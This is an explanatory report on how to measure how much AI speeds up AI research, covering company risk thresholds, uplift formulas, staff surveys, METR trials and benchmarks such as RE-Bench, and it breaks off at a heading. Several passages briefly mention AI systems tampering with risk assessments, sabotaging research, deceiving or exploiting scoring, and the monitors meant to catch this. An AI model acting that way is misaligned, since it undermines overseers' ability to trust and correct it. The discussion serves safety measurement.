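# Designing trustworthy benchmarks for measuring how much AI systems accelerate AI research

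## Why risk thresholds depend on measuring AI's help with AI research

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the work of making AI systems more capable. It includes devising better training methods, building the software and computing clusters used for training, and testing the results. AI systems already do some of this work, and the companies building the most advanced ones expect them to do much more. These companies see this as both a business opportunity and a hazard, because a system that speeds up the creation of its successors leaves people less time to notice problems. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have therefore included thresholds for AI assistance with AI research in their safety policies. At these thresholds, they would tighten security, produce stronger arguments for safety or, in some circumstances, stop. To apply such a threshold, a developer has to know how much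 AI is helping, and the field has no common way to measure that.

Acceleration is the current rate of AI progress divided by the rate in a stated baseline period, so "2x" means two baseline years of progress in one year. Labour uplift is the factor by which AI multiplies what researchers get done in a given time. A company can have high labour uplift but much less acceleration, because progress also depends on other things, most of all computing power. An acceleration threshold is a level of acceleration, or of research automation, at which a developer's policy calls for stronger safeguards or a stronger safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting.

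### What AI researchers do, and how a test imitates it

Most of the work concerns large language models, which are programs containing billions of numbers called weights. Developers train a model by repeatedly adjusting its weights to reduce its errors on huge quantities of text and other data. A research project usually begins with an idea, such as that a different mixture of training data would make a model better at mathematics. Researchers write code to prepare the data, then train several small models on specialised chips, some with the new mixture and some without. The runs may take hours or weeks. The researchers then check whether any difference is larger than chance would produce, whether a bug caused it, and whether it would persist in a model a hundred times the size. Meanwhile, engineers keep thousands of chips working together, trace faults and rewrite programs to run faster.

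An AI system does not help equally with every part of AI research. Coding is probably the easiest part to hand over, because researchers can run the code and see whether it works. A system's judgement about which experiments deserve scarce computing time is much harder to check, because the answer may take months and nobody runs the rejected experiments.

A benchmark is a fixed test with a scoring rule, used to compare different systems or successive versions of the same one. A task benchmark for AI R&D consists of research or engineering tasks, such as making a slow training program faster, and its makers usually compare the scores with those of human experts who attempted the same tasks. A language model by itself only produces text, so to take such a test it has to work as an agent, a system that receives a goal, acts on a computer, looks at what happened and continues. The software that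 gives the model tools, memory and repeated attempts is called its scaffold. The same model can do much better in one scaffold than in another, so a score measures the model and scaffold together. What surrounds the model also matters outside the test. In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google expects any speed-up of research to come from "systems of models integrated with workflows, rather than the model alone".

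Elicitation is the effort testers make to get a model's best performance. Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is, and even a model's own developer can fall short. In October 2024, Anthropic recorded in its online log of safety policy changes that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques (Anthropic, 2026). These included chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons step by step before it answers, and best-of-N, in which the model tries several times and testers keep the best attempt. Anthropic thought the risk of a substantial underestimate was low, and began to track such gaps systematically.

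For most dangers, a developer has to worry that an outsider will try harder than its own testers did to draw out a model's abilities. Google makes an exception for AI R&D because it does not expect any other group to try significantly harder than Google itself to do AI research with Google's models. It therefore counts its own record of speeding up research as evidence alongside formal tests. That seems reasonable, and it also means that much of the best evidence is inside the company.

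### The wording of the thresholds

Anthropic and OpenAI have overlapping reasons for watching this capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that faster AI R&D could by itself cause all the other threats in the policy, including biological weapons, to develop very quickly. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) raises the concern that new capabilities would appear faster than the company's oversight practices could identify and reduce the risks, including the risk of losing human control of the system. Anthropic adds that by the time AI has largely automated research, AI systems might also be doing much of the analysis behind the risk assessments, and people would have to consider whether those systems had tampered with it.

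Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 8 July 2026. Its threshold covers automated R&D in several fields, including energy, robotics and weapons development, but for now Anthropic evaluates only AI R&D, which it finds easier to assess. Meeting either of two conditions is enough to cross the threshold.

One condition is that Anthropic's models can replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, which Anthropic takes to mean within a factor of five.

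The other condition, which Anthropic calls "dramatic acceleration", requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" double the rate of progress in aggregate AI capabilities. Doubling here means two baseline years of progress in one year, not a doubling of researchers' productivity. The new rate must be double both the rate that Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions to research and the fastest rate that it has actually seen without them over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that the automation of research or engineering, rather than more staff, more computing power or a general rise in productivity, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so that even greater acceleration would seem likely if the trend continued. The condition therefore requires a large effect on the rate of progress, but only a plausible case that automation caused a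 substantial part of it.

Anthropic has revised its AI R&D threshold several times since introducing it in October 2024. In March 2025 it split the threshold into two levels, one for fully automating entry-level research work and one for dramatically accelerating what it then called effective scaling. In February 2026 it decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the entry-level threshold, but admitted that ruling this out with confidence was becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would have liked. Later that month it fully rewrote the policy. The new version referred to compressing two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean either the pace of progress or the productivity of researchers, and in April Anthropic specified that it meant the pace of progress.

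The July revision addressed a case in which overall AI progress is steady or slowing but would be far slower without AI tools. Anthropic decided that this would not count, because whatever was holding progress back might continue to offset the help from AI, and the threshold is meant to identify the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same. AI could therefore do a very large part of a company's research without triggering the acceleration condition, as long as the overall pace did not rise. Only the substitution condition could then detect it. Anthropic concedes in the same entry that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

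OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting it, but OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the 2025 version on 1 September. That version has two levels for what OpenAI calls AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High level when its impact is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", relative to those researchers' baseline in 2024. This describes labour uplift but gives no figure for it. The Critical level is fully automated AI R&D, and OpenAI gives two indicators of it. The leading indicator is an agent that works as a superhuman research scientist. The lagging indicator is an improvement of one model generation, such as from o1 to o3, in one fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 (OpenAI's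 example is four weeks), sustained for several months.

Version 3.1 of Google's framework, published in April 2026, also has two levels. A model reaches the acceleration level when its use to speed up AI development has "substantially" accelerated AI progress from historical rates. It reaches the automation level when it could take over the whole job of any Google research team that works on making AI more capable, at roughly the same total cost. Google doesn't set a number for either level.

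Two of the three companies give a figure for acceleration. Anthropic's is 2x, and OpenAI's is in effect 5x at its Critical level, with no figure at its High level. If all three companies measured progress in the same way from the same baseline and found that AI had accelerated it 3x, Anthropic would have crossed its threshold. OpenAI would be well short of its 5x lagging indicator, though perhaps long past its High level, and Google would have to decide what "substantially" means. In practice, the companies also use different baselines. OpenAI uses the year 2024, Google uses historical rates, and Anthropic uses the period before AI helped significantly.

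The thresholds also differ in when a developer can know that it has crossed one. Google's acceleration level describes something that has already happened, so Google sets "alert thresholds" a little before each level to gain some warning, and adjusts them if progress is reducing the safety margin. Anthropic can act on an expectation, which is quicker but relies on forecasts that outsiders may be unable to check. The difference has already mattered. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, thought it plausible in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's models had crossed the line by mid-July 2026. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a November filing in which Anthropic declared the threshold met because of what it expected from future models.

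### Why a developer might want the figure higher, or lower

A high acceleration figure is good for an AI company's business. If the company sells coding agents, evidence that its own researchers get more done with them helps it sell them, and ambitious researchers will probably prefer an employer whose tools multiply their work. Investors can also take a rising figure as a sign that the company's strategy is working, since AI companies plan to automate AI research. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* (September 2026) lists building an automated AI researcher among the company's main goals. Anthropic applied in October to sell shares to the public with its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) reads the core business plan in that document as "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, and notes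 Anthropic's claim that it will lose to its rivals if it fails at this. He puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion.

A result above a threshold, on the other hand, is expensive for a company and limits what it can do. OpenAI must have stronger security controls at its High level, and at its Critical level it commits to halting further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Google recommends a higher grade of protection for model weights at each of its two levels, and requires a safety case before it releases the model or uses it internally in high-risk ways. For the automation level, Google wants exceptional security even though this may have "substantial innovation costs", and it says the whole industry would have to adopt such security for it to do much good.

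Anthropic's obligations are more conditional. It plans to log all critical AI development activity and use AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behavior by human or AI insiders. It also plans ambitious security projects and more demanding tests of its own safeguards. If it publishes a risk report with significant redactions on a model over the threshold, at least one outside reviewer must see a version with almost nothing removed and comment publicly. Anthropic promises to delay development as needed if it has a clear lead and cannot yet make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. It promises the same if it has strong evidence that every competitor with a model over the threshold can make that argument, and its own protections fall short of theirs. In other situations, it says it would strongly consider a pause, but it does not commit to one.

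The closest available example of how large these burdens are comes from cybersecurity. In August 2026 OpenAI concluded that its forthcoming model Astra might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20% of compute, which is a lot for a business limited mainly by computing power. In September OpenAI confirmed that Astra was its first model to reach that level, and set out the stronger safeguards under which it would release the model. This suggests that crossing a Critical line need not end a project. A developer that expects to follow the same course with AI R&D therefore has less to fear from an honest figure than it would if crossing the line meant a halt.

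Whether a company has more reason to overstate or understate its acceleration figure presumably depends on how close the figure is to a threshold. Far below the threshold, the company loses little by reporting a generous estimate. Near it, the most convenient estimate is one that impresses investors but stays just under the threshold. None of this is evidence that any company has shaded its numbers, and companies that sell shares in the United States also face legal liability for material misstatements to investors. That liability is a good deterrent to fabrication, but a weaker one when a company is choosing between two defensible methods, one of which gives 1.8x and the other 2.1x. Estimating acceleration involves many such choices.

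Most of the people who make those choices work for the company that is under pressure. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, also an employee, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. At OpenAI, an internal group makes recommendations that the company's leadership can accept or reject, with oversight from a board committee. The forum essay *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* observes that, according to OpenAI's published safety documentation for its model GPT-5.5, outside organisations had tested for biological and cyber risks but not for self-improvement. The essay proposes giving independent bodies the decision itself. Governments also have an interest, because company frameworks of this kind served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act, according to *Anthropic's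 RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI.

### Benchmark bodies in the computer industry

Computer makers faced a simpler version of the problem in the 1980s, when each could choose its own tests to advertise, or its own variant of a common test, and customers had little reason to believe the results. In 1988 the industry analyst Omri Serlin persuaded eight companies to form the Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC), which measures how many database transactions a complete system can handle in a given time and how much the system costs relative to that performance. In the same year a small group of workstation makers, including Apollo, Hewlett-Packard, MIPS and Sun, founded what is now the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), best known for its tests of processor speed. Engineers and academics from Google, Baidu, Harvard, Stanford and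 Berkeley started MLPerf, the equivalent for machine learning, in 2018, and its backers created the nonprofit MLCommons in 2020 to run it. MLCommons measures how fast systems train a model to a target quality and how fast they run a trained one. It also tests how much a better training algorithm shortens training, which comes fairly close to measuring one part of AI progress. Rival vendors accepted common rules because good results did little for them while buyers distrusted all such results, and because no vendor would readily accept a test that a competitor controlled. But computer makers nearly always want higher scores, so these bodies developed their rules mainly to prevent exaggeration.

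## What acceleration means and how it differs from productivity

Figures for how much AI was helping Anthropic varied widely in 2026. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were producing eight times as many lines of code per day as they had a few years earlier. Its staff put their own productivity gain at about 4x in a March survey and about 12x in informal polls in October. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reported METR's estimate that the company's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before. These figures could all be right because they measure different things, and only METR's is an estimate of acceleration.

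Four quantities are easy to confuse. Task speedup is the time a task takes without AI divided by the time it takes with AI. Labour uplift covers all of a researcher's work, including the reading, thinking and meetings in which AI may help less. The rate of algorithmic progress is how fast researchers find methods that reach the same performance with less computing power. Acceleration is based on the overall rate of AI progress, which also includes the gains from training with more computing power. A large task speedup usually produces a smaller labour uplift, a still smaller increase in the rate of algorithmic progress, and the smallest increase in the overall rate of AI progress.

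### From one task to a researcher's whole job

Computer engineers use Amdahl's law to work out how much faster a program runs when they speed up only part of it. The same law applies to a research project. If AI speeds up a fraction *p* of the work by a factor *s* and leaves the rest alone, the labour uplift *L* is:

L = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a project takes 100 days, 60 of them spent on coding, and AI makes the coding ten times faster. The coding now takes 6 days and everything else still takes 40, so the project takes 46 days and goes about 2.2 times faster. Even if the coding took no time, the other 40 days would limit the speedup to 2.5x.

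Amdahl's law assumes that people carry on doing the same project. In practice, when code becomes cheap, researchers write more of it. According to Brinsa, an Anthropic researcher told METR that staff now test many more ideas, including some that they would once have passed over because the coding took a day or two. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, allows for this with a standard formula from economics:

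L = (p·s^(σ−1) + 1 − p)^(1/(σ−1))

The new term, σ, is the elasticity of substitution. It describes how well extra code can make up for a shortage of other work, such as deciding what to test. At σ = 0, extra code cannot make up for the shortage at all, and the formula reduces to Amdahl's law. At σ = 1, the formula becomes L = s^p, which economists call the Cobb-Douglas case, and the project in the example goes 4 times faster instead of 2.2. The same tools and share of coding can therefore give an uplift almost twice as large, depending on how well researchers can use the extra code.

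Kwa applied this to Anthropic's code figures, assuming that coding took half of researchers' time before AI and that AI helped only with coding. If code output rose eightfold, the Cobb-Douglas case gives an uplift of √8, or about 2.8x. The result barely changes for any σ between 0.5 and 2. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers move their time away from coding, so an eightfold rise in output requires a much larger speedup per hour of coding. If code is a good substitute, they spend most of their day coding, and a smaller hourly speedup is enough. These effects almost cancel at an eightfold increase, but would not at other values. Strict Amdahl's law does not fit the figures, because with half of the time spent on coding, it would allow code output to double at most.

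The eightfold figure is the weak point because it counts lines of code. Anthropic calls it "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". AI tends to write longer code than people do for the same purpose. In a 2025 METR trial, developers added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is now 1.83 times as long for the same function, and AI helps less with the most important code, Kwa's estimate falls to between 1.8x and 2.1x. People also ask AI for code they would never have bothered to write themselves. Kwa's colleagues, for example, have used AI to redo a project's entire statistical method for a single check. However, even a 1.3x speedup on work other than coding would raise his figure from 2.8x to 3.2x. He settles on about 2.5x for coding agents alone, and notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

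### From researchers' output to the pace of AI progress

Researchers who work faster still have to wait for their experiments. In interviews for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, most AI researchers said the main constraint on faster progress was the time experiments take to run. One said a backlog of experiments was already waiting for computing power, so abundant AI labour would not produce an enormous speedup.

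A simple way to represent this constraint is another Cobb-Douglas formula, this time with labour and experimental computing power as the two inputs:

A = L^a × C^(1−a)

Here *A* is the rate of algorithmic progress relative to baseline, *C* is the computing power available for experiments relative to the baseline trend, and *a* describes how much progress depends on labour. If labour and computing power matter equally, *a* is one half, and when computing power is on trend, *A* is the square root of labour uplift. The 2.2x uplift in the coding example would then make algorithmic progress about 1.5 times as fast.

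The overall rate combines better algorithms with larger training runs. These multiply each other's effects, so their growth rates add up as logarithms:

G = w·A + (1 − w)·K

*G* is acceleration, *w* is the share of baseline progress that came from algorithms, and *K* is the growth rate of training compute relative to its baseline rate. If algorithms and compute contributed equally and compute keeps growing as before, the tenfold speedup on most of a researcher's work in the coding example makes AI progress about 24% faster (*G* ≈ 1.24).

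A numerical example in a footnote to Anthropic's policy shows how hard it is to double the rate of progress. Suppose a company's training compute and algorithmic efficiency each normally grow 3x a year, so effective scale grows 9x. Fitting two years of progress into one requires 81x growth (9 × 9). If compute still grows only 3x, algorithmic efficiency has to grow 27x. That is three years of ordinary algorithmic progress in one year (3 × 3 × 3). If the rate of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour, researchers need a ninefold productivity uplift to triple it.

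If "double" meant going from 9x to 18x a year, algorithms would have to improve only 6x a year, about 1.6 times their baseline rate in logarithms, and a labour uplift of 2.7x would be enough. Doubling researchers' output would produce an acceleration of only about 1.2x.

### How much the assumptions matter

The ninefold figure depends on the two shares, *a* and *w*, and nobody knows either of them precisely. Redwood Research, in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, prefers a labour exponent of 0.55 and attributes about two thirds of progress to algorithms. Redwood, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, considers exponents from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. The labour uplift needed for a 2x acceleration, with compute on its baseline trend, varies enormously within that range:

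| Labour exponent (*a*) | Algorithms supply half of baseline progress | Algorithms supply two thirds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 4.8x | 3.7x |
| 0.55 | 7.4x | 5.3x |
| 0.5 | 9x | 6.3x |
| 0.3 | 39x | 21x |

Published estimates differ about as much. Redwood estimates 5.3x and understands the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to imply around 8x. Kwa gets 3.5x because he applies the exponent of 0.55 directly to the 2x threshold and leaves out the share of progress that comes from larger training runs. Anthropic stated in April, when its staff were reporting a 4x gain, that a doubling would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed. Read literally, that is about 40x. Redwood was very sceptical of this figure and asked Anthropic either to publish the model behind it or to let outsiders review it privately. A 40x requirement is hard to reconcile with Redwood's preferred values, under which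 a 40x gain would make progress more than five times as fast. The formulas give a requirement of about 40x if labour matters very little (an exponent of 0.3) and algorithms supplied half of baseline progress. Much of the disagreement over whether Anthropic was near its threshold in the spring may therefore have been about the value of this exponent.

Compute might also depart from its baseline trend. If training compute grew 9x a year instead of 3x, algorithms would need to supply only 9x of the 81x, which is twice their baseline rate, and a fourfold labour uplift would be enough. More compute for experiments would also speed up algorithmic progress without any help from AI. Anthropic's threshold also depends on what caused the doubling, so an estimate of acceleration is of little use for applying it without a record of how fast training compute and experiment compute each grew.

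All of these figures describe the rate of progress at one moment, so they leave out how improvements get harder to find. Researchers generally find the easy ones early, and each later one takes more work. Before AI helped much, companies offset this by hiring more people and buying more computing power. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) points out that faster progress also uses up the easy improvements faster. In the usual economic model, the growth rate of research effort has to rise in proportion to the rate of progress. If effort had to double every year to keep algorithmic progress at its baseline rate, it would have to grow eightfold every year to keep it at three times that rate. Hiring and computing power continue to grow at roughly their old pace, so the uplift from AI has to keep rising to sustain faster progress. A constant ninefold uplift would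 double the pace of AI progress for a while, but the pace would then fall back towards the baseline.

Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its assessment of Anthropic, starts with algorithmic progress two to three times as fast as before. Squaring that speedup gives a labour uplift of 4x to 9x. She raises the estimate to about 10x for a company that has already been progressing at double speed for several months, and stresses that it could be substantially more or less.

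AI research can keep accelerating despite diminishing returns. Forethought, a research nonprofit, compared how fast AI software was improving with how fast research effort had to grow to sustain that improvement, and found that the software was probably improving faster. If so, AI that did all of the research could improve itself enough to supply the extra effort that harder ideas require. While people still do part of the research, whether it keeps accelerating depends on how much of their work each new model takes over.

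### What researchers report and what a trial measured

Asking researchers is the easiest way to estimate labour uplift, and METR has tested how well people can judge their own. Between February and June 2025, it paid experienced open-source developers to work on their existing projects. The developers described each task before starting it, and METR then decided at random whether they could use AI on it. Tasks took 19% longer on average with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer, but the developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster. They had overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.4.

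That result is old for this field, and Kwa attributes part of the misjudgement to inexperience with AI tools, which is not a problem at Anthropic. METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers, ten of them from the original group, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in a February update that tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. Tasks took the new recruits 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include no effect, but METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger than these estimates.

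More developers refused to join METR's trial because they would have to do half of their work without AI, although a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably contributed. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks that they did not want to do without AI. One said he avoided submitting work that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take him 20 by hand. The trial therefore missed many of the people and tasks that AI helped most. Some developers also ran several AI agents at once or did other work while an agent was busy, so METR could no longer tell how long a task had taken. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls the method unreliable in its current form. METR is considering shorter, more intensive trials with higher pay. It might also assign each developer to work either entirely with AI or entirely without it, though this would discourage even more people from joining.

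A researcher at METR also tried an easier method that needs no control group. He collected 5,305 records of sessions in which seven METR staff used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, in January 2026. An AI model estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, and he compared these estimates with the time the staff actually spent. The estimated time savings were roughly 1.5x to 13x (METR, 2026). These are speedups on tasks for which the staff had chosen to use the agent. By Amdahl's law, a 13x speedup on 60% of a project gives an uplift of just over 2.2x, barely more than a 10x speedup would give.

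The wording of a question strongly affects what people report. In a METR survey of engineers and researchers, the median respondent said that AI had made their work 3 times faster but had multiplied the value of what they produced by only 1.4 to 2. METR (2026) had expected a gap in this direction, since people spend some of the time they save on less valuable work. Respondents put the increase in value at 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, and expected 2.5x for March 2027.

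"Productivity" is even less precise. Redwood Research separates four things that a person might mean by a 4x gain:

- The company would do equally well without AI if everyone worked four times as fast at everything, including thinking and meetings.
- It would do equally well without AI if it had four times as many people with similar skills.
- Last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI.
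- AI did three quarters of the work.

The formulas for acceleration need what Redwood calls serial labour acceleration, which is how many times faster staff work. Making staff four times faster is worth far more than having four times as many, because a team of four rarely gets four times as much done as one person. Last week's work is a poor guide to this speedup, because it includes tasks that nobody would have attempted without AI. When Anthropic's staff reported 4x in March, Redwood put their serial labour acceleration at about 1.55x, with low confidence. METR (2026) criticised an earlier survey of Anthropic staff for its sample size and framing, among other things.

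In the October polls, which were even less formal, Anthropic's staff voted with emoji reactions on Slack. On average, they reported that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR used the polls in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but treated them as very loose evidence, Brinsa reports. Cotra notes that 12x is surprisingly close to the tenfold uplift she had estimated from the pace of progress. The match is some reassurance that the numbers are not absurd. But staff were asked about speed at their own work, which is not quite the same as labour uplift, and Cotra's estimate could easily have been half or twice as large.

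Even if the 12x uplift were exactly right, acceleration would remain uncertain. An uplift of 12x implies an acceleration of about 2.2x with equal shares and the square root of labour, but anything from about 1.6x to 4.1x across the range of exponents and shares in the table. If the poll was wrong and the true uplift was 6x, the same calculation with equal shares gives 1.7x. Anthropic's staff would therefore only have to overestimate their speed by a factor of two, not much worse than the developers did in METR's first trial, for the company to wrongly conclude that it had crossed its threshold.

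### Measures that a company could record

Better estimates need data that companies mostly do not publish. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes fourteen measures of how far AI has automated AI research and of the consequences. Several would supply a term missing from the formulas above, although the measures were not designed around such formulas.

| Measure | What a company or outside group would record | Use in estimating acceleration |
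|---|---|---|
| AI R&D evaluations | Scores of AI agents on research and engineering tasks | Early sign of task speedup |
| Human and AI comparisons | Performance of people, AI and mixed teams on the same tasks | Task speedup |
| Oversight tests | How often safeguards catch an AI instructed to sabotage research | None directly |
| Misalignment evaluations | Tendency and ability to deceive, sabotage or exploit scoring | None directly |
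| Compute efficiency | Yearly fall in the computing power needed for a fixed performance | Algorithmic progress |
| Staff views | Self-reported AI use and gains, by type of task | Labour uplift |
| High-stakes decisions | AI's part in decisions such as launching a training run | Help with research judgement |
| Researchers' time | Hours spent on each activity, from tracking software | Share of work that AI speeds up |
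| Oversight retrospectives | Defects in AI-produced code and analysis, by level of review | Check on the quality of output |
| Subversion incidents | Attempts by AI systems to undermine real research | None directly |
| Headcount | Number, seniority and performance of researchers | Growth in human labour |
| Use of compute | Division of computing power among research activities | Growth in experimental and training compute |
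| Capital share | Computing costs as a percentage of AI R&D spending | Rough guide to the labour exponent |
| Permission lists | Actions that AI may take with and without human approval | Extent of automation |

Records of researchers' time would probably help most with measuring labour uplift. They would replace the guess that coding takes half of a researcher's day, and a change in that share over time would indicate how well code substitutes for other work. Chan and colleagues rate collecting these records as moderately feasible, given the privacy concerns, and AI could do much of the sorting. But software cannot record the time someone spends thinking about a problem on the way home, or measure whether an hour of checking AI output is more tiring than an hour of writing code.

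The capital share could help estimate the exponent that causes much of the disagreement. In a Cobb-Douglas model, a company that spends its money well divides it between labour and computing power in proportion to their exponents. The raw share would be misleading because it also includes the cost of large training runs and of running AI agents that act as additional labour. A company would have to subtract these costs using its records of compute use. Even then, the share may not match the exponents, because companies may spend badly or face shortages of chips or researchers that money cannot quickly fix.

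Compute efficiency comes closest to measuring algorithmic progress itself, and it would not depend on how productive people feel. To measure it, a company compares how much computing power its older and newer methods need to reach the same score, which may require training models that it would not otherwise build. The company cannot tell from the result whether AI, new staff or better data caused an improvement. The result can also depend on model size, because some methods save far more computing power in large models than in small ones. Compute efficiency does not measure the best performance a company can reach regardless of cost.

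Chan and colleagues suggest that companies could confidentially give governments the more sensitive figures, such as the capital share and the use of compute, perhaps as industry-wide totals. Benchmark results are much less sensitive, and companies already publish them. But most of these benchmarks test software engineering and leave out work such as choosing which research ideas to pursue. Rising scores can therefore be evidence that automation is getting closer, but they don't measure how far away it is.

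## What research-task benchmarks test and what they leave out

To build a task benchmark for AI research, testers prepare an environment, which is a computer with the code, data and chips the task needs. They usually add a starting solution, a working but mediocre attempt for the agent to improve. They write a scoring function, a program that runs the agent's work and turns the result into a number, and they set limits on time and computing power. Most also collect results from human experts on the same task, because the agent's score is hard to interpret without a human score to compare it with. Each of these choices affects the result, and the limits alone can determine whether people or AI score higher.

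### RE-Bench and the time budget

METR published *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues) in November 2024, when o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were among the best models available. *RE-Bench* includes 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 experts across seven environments. The tasks include predicting the best settings for a large training run from much smaller runs and writing a scaffold that helps a model solve programming puzzles.

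The Optimize LLM Foundry task starts with a working but inefficient script that fine-tunes a language model, which means training an existing model a little further on new data. The expert or agent has to make the script faster without changing what it does, perhaps by finding steps that leave the chips idle or by changing how the chips share data. The scoring function times the new script. It also checks that the resulting model is nearly the same as the one the original script produces, because otherwise a script could get the best time by skipping the training.

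Scores are on a logarithmic scale, with the starting solution at 0 and a strong solution by the benchmark's makers at 1. If the starting script took four minutes and the makers' version took one, a script that ran in two minutes would score 0.5 and one that ran in 30 seconds would score 1.5. Across all seven environments, 82% of the experts' attempts scored above zero and 24% matched or beat the makers' solution, so the tasks were feasible but hard.

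Wijk and colleagues found that experts gained more from extra time than AI agents did. With two hours per environment, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts, but with eight hours the experts were narrowly ahead. The experts scored twice as high as the best agent when each had 32 hours, spread over separate attempts of which only the best counted. The agents could produce and test solutions more than ten times as fast as people, so they had made many attempts while an expert was still getting to know the code. Most of those attempts were worthless, but a few were excellent. On a task that involved writing a fast program for a graphics chip, both models beat all nine experts who tried it.

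In 2024, a company could have honestly reported that AI was four times as good as experts at research engineering, or half as good, depending on the time limit it chose. Hours are also an odd basis for this comparison, because an hour of an agent's work cost far less than an hour of an expert's.

RE-Bench is designed to give early warning that AI agents could take over the jobs of research experts. If agents do much worse than experts with the same resources, even after testers have tried hard to get the agents' best performance, they probably cannot take over those jobs. A high score does not show that they can, because the tasks are smaller than real research projects and have clearer goals and quicker feedback.

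### Competitions and replications

OpenAI's MLE-bench, released in October 2024, has a cheaper human baseline. It consists of 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate model for a given dataset. Testers compare the agent's results with the original leaderboards and count how often it would have won a medal. The best agent at release, which used o1-preview, earned at least a bronze in about 17% of competitions with one try and about 34% with eight. Many winning solutions are public, so a model may have been trained on them.

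PaperBench, which OpenAI published in April 2025, tests whether agents can reproduce the results of 20 recent machine learning papers without the original code. The papers' authors helped write marking schemes with 8,316 items in total, and a language model did the marking. The best agent at release scored 21%. On three of the papers, people with doctoral training in machine learning scored 41% after 48 hours of work, while the best model on those papers scored 27%.

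The models behind those scores are now several generations old. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that public models now usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation tasks. That makes it more important to know what benchmark tasks leave out. Kaggle supplies the problem, the data and the definition of success, and PaperBench supplies an idea that someone has already found to work.

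### The time horizon

Scores from different benchmarks are hard to compare, and each benchmark is useful only until models reach its ceiling. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed a common unit, the time a skilled person needs for a task. METR assembled 170 tasks, including the seven from RE-Bench. The shortest, such as picking which of four files probably contains a password, take a person about a second. Writing a script to convert data from one format to another takes about an hour, and the longest tasks take around 30 hours. To estimate these times, the researchers used more than 800 attempts by people, totalling 2,529 hours.

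METR runs each agent several times on every task and fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

*P* is the probability that the agent succeeds at a task that takes a person time *t*. The analysts choose the values of *h* and β that best match the agent's successes and failures. *h* is the 50% time horizon, and β describes how steeply success falls each time the task doubles in length. If an agent has a horizon of two hours and β is 0.6, the curve gives these predictions:

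| Time the task takes a person | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 86% |
| 30 minutes | 77% |
| 1 hour | 65% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 35% |
| 8 hours | 23% |

The same curve crosses 80% at about 24 minutes, so this agent's 80% horizon is about a fifth of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found a similar ratio. The 80% horizon is more relevant to a company that needs dependable work.

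A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, not to how long an agent works unattended. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents usually finish several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies from one two-hour task to another, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

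In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues estimated the horizon of leading models at about 50 minutes and found that it had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. The chart of this trend became one of the best-known in AI. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project called it the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI.

### Objections to the curve

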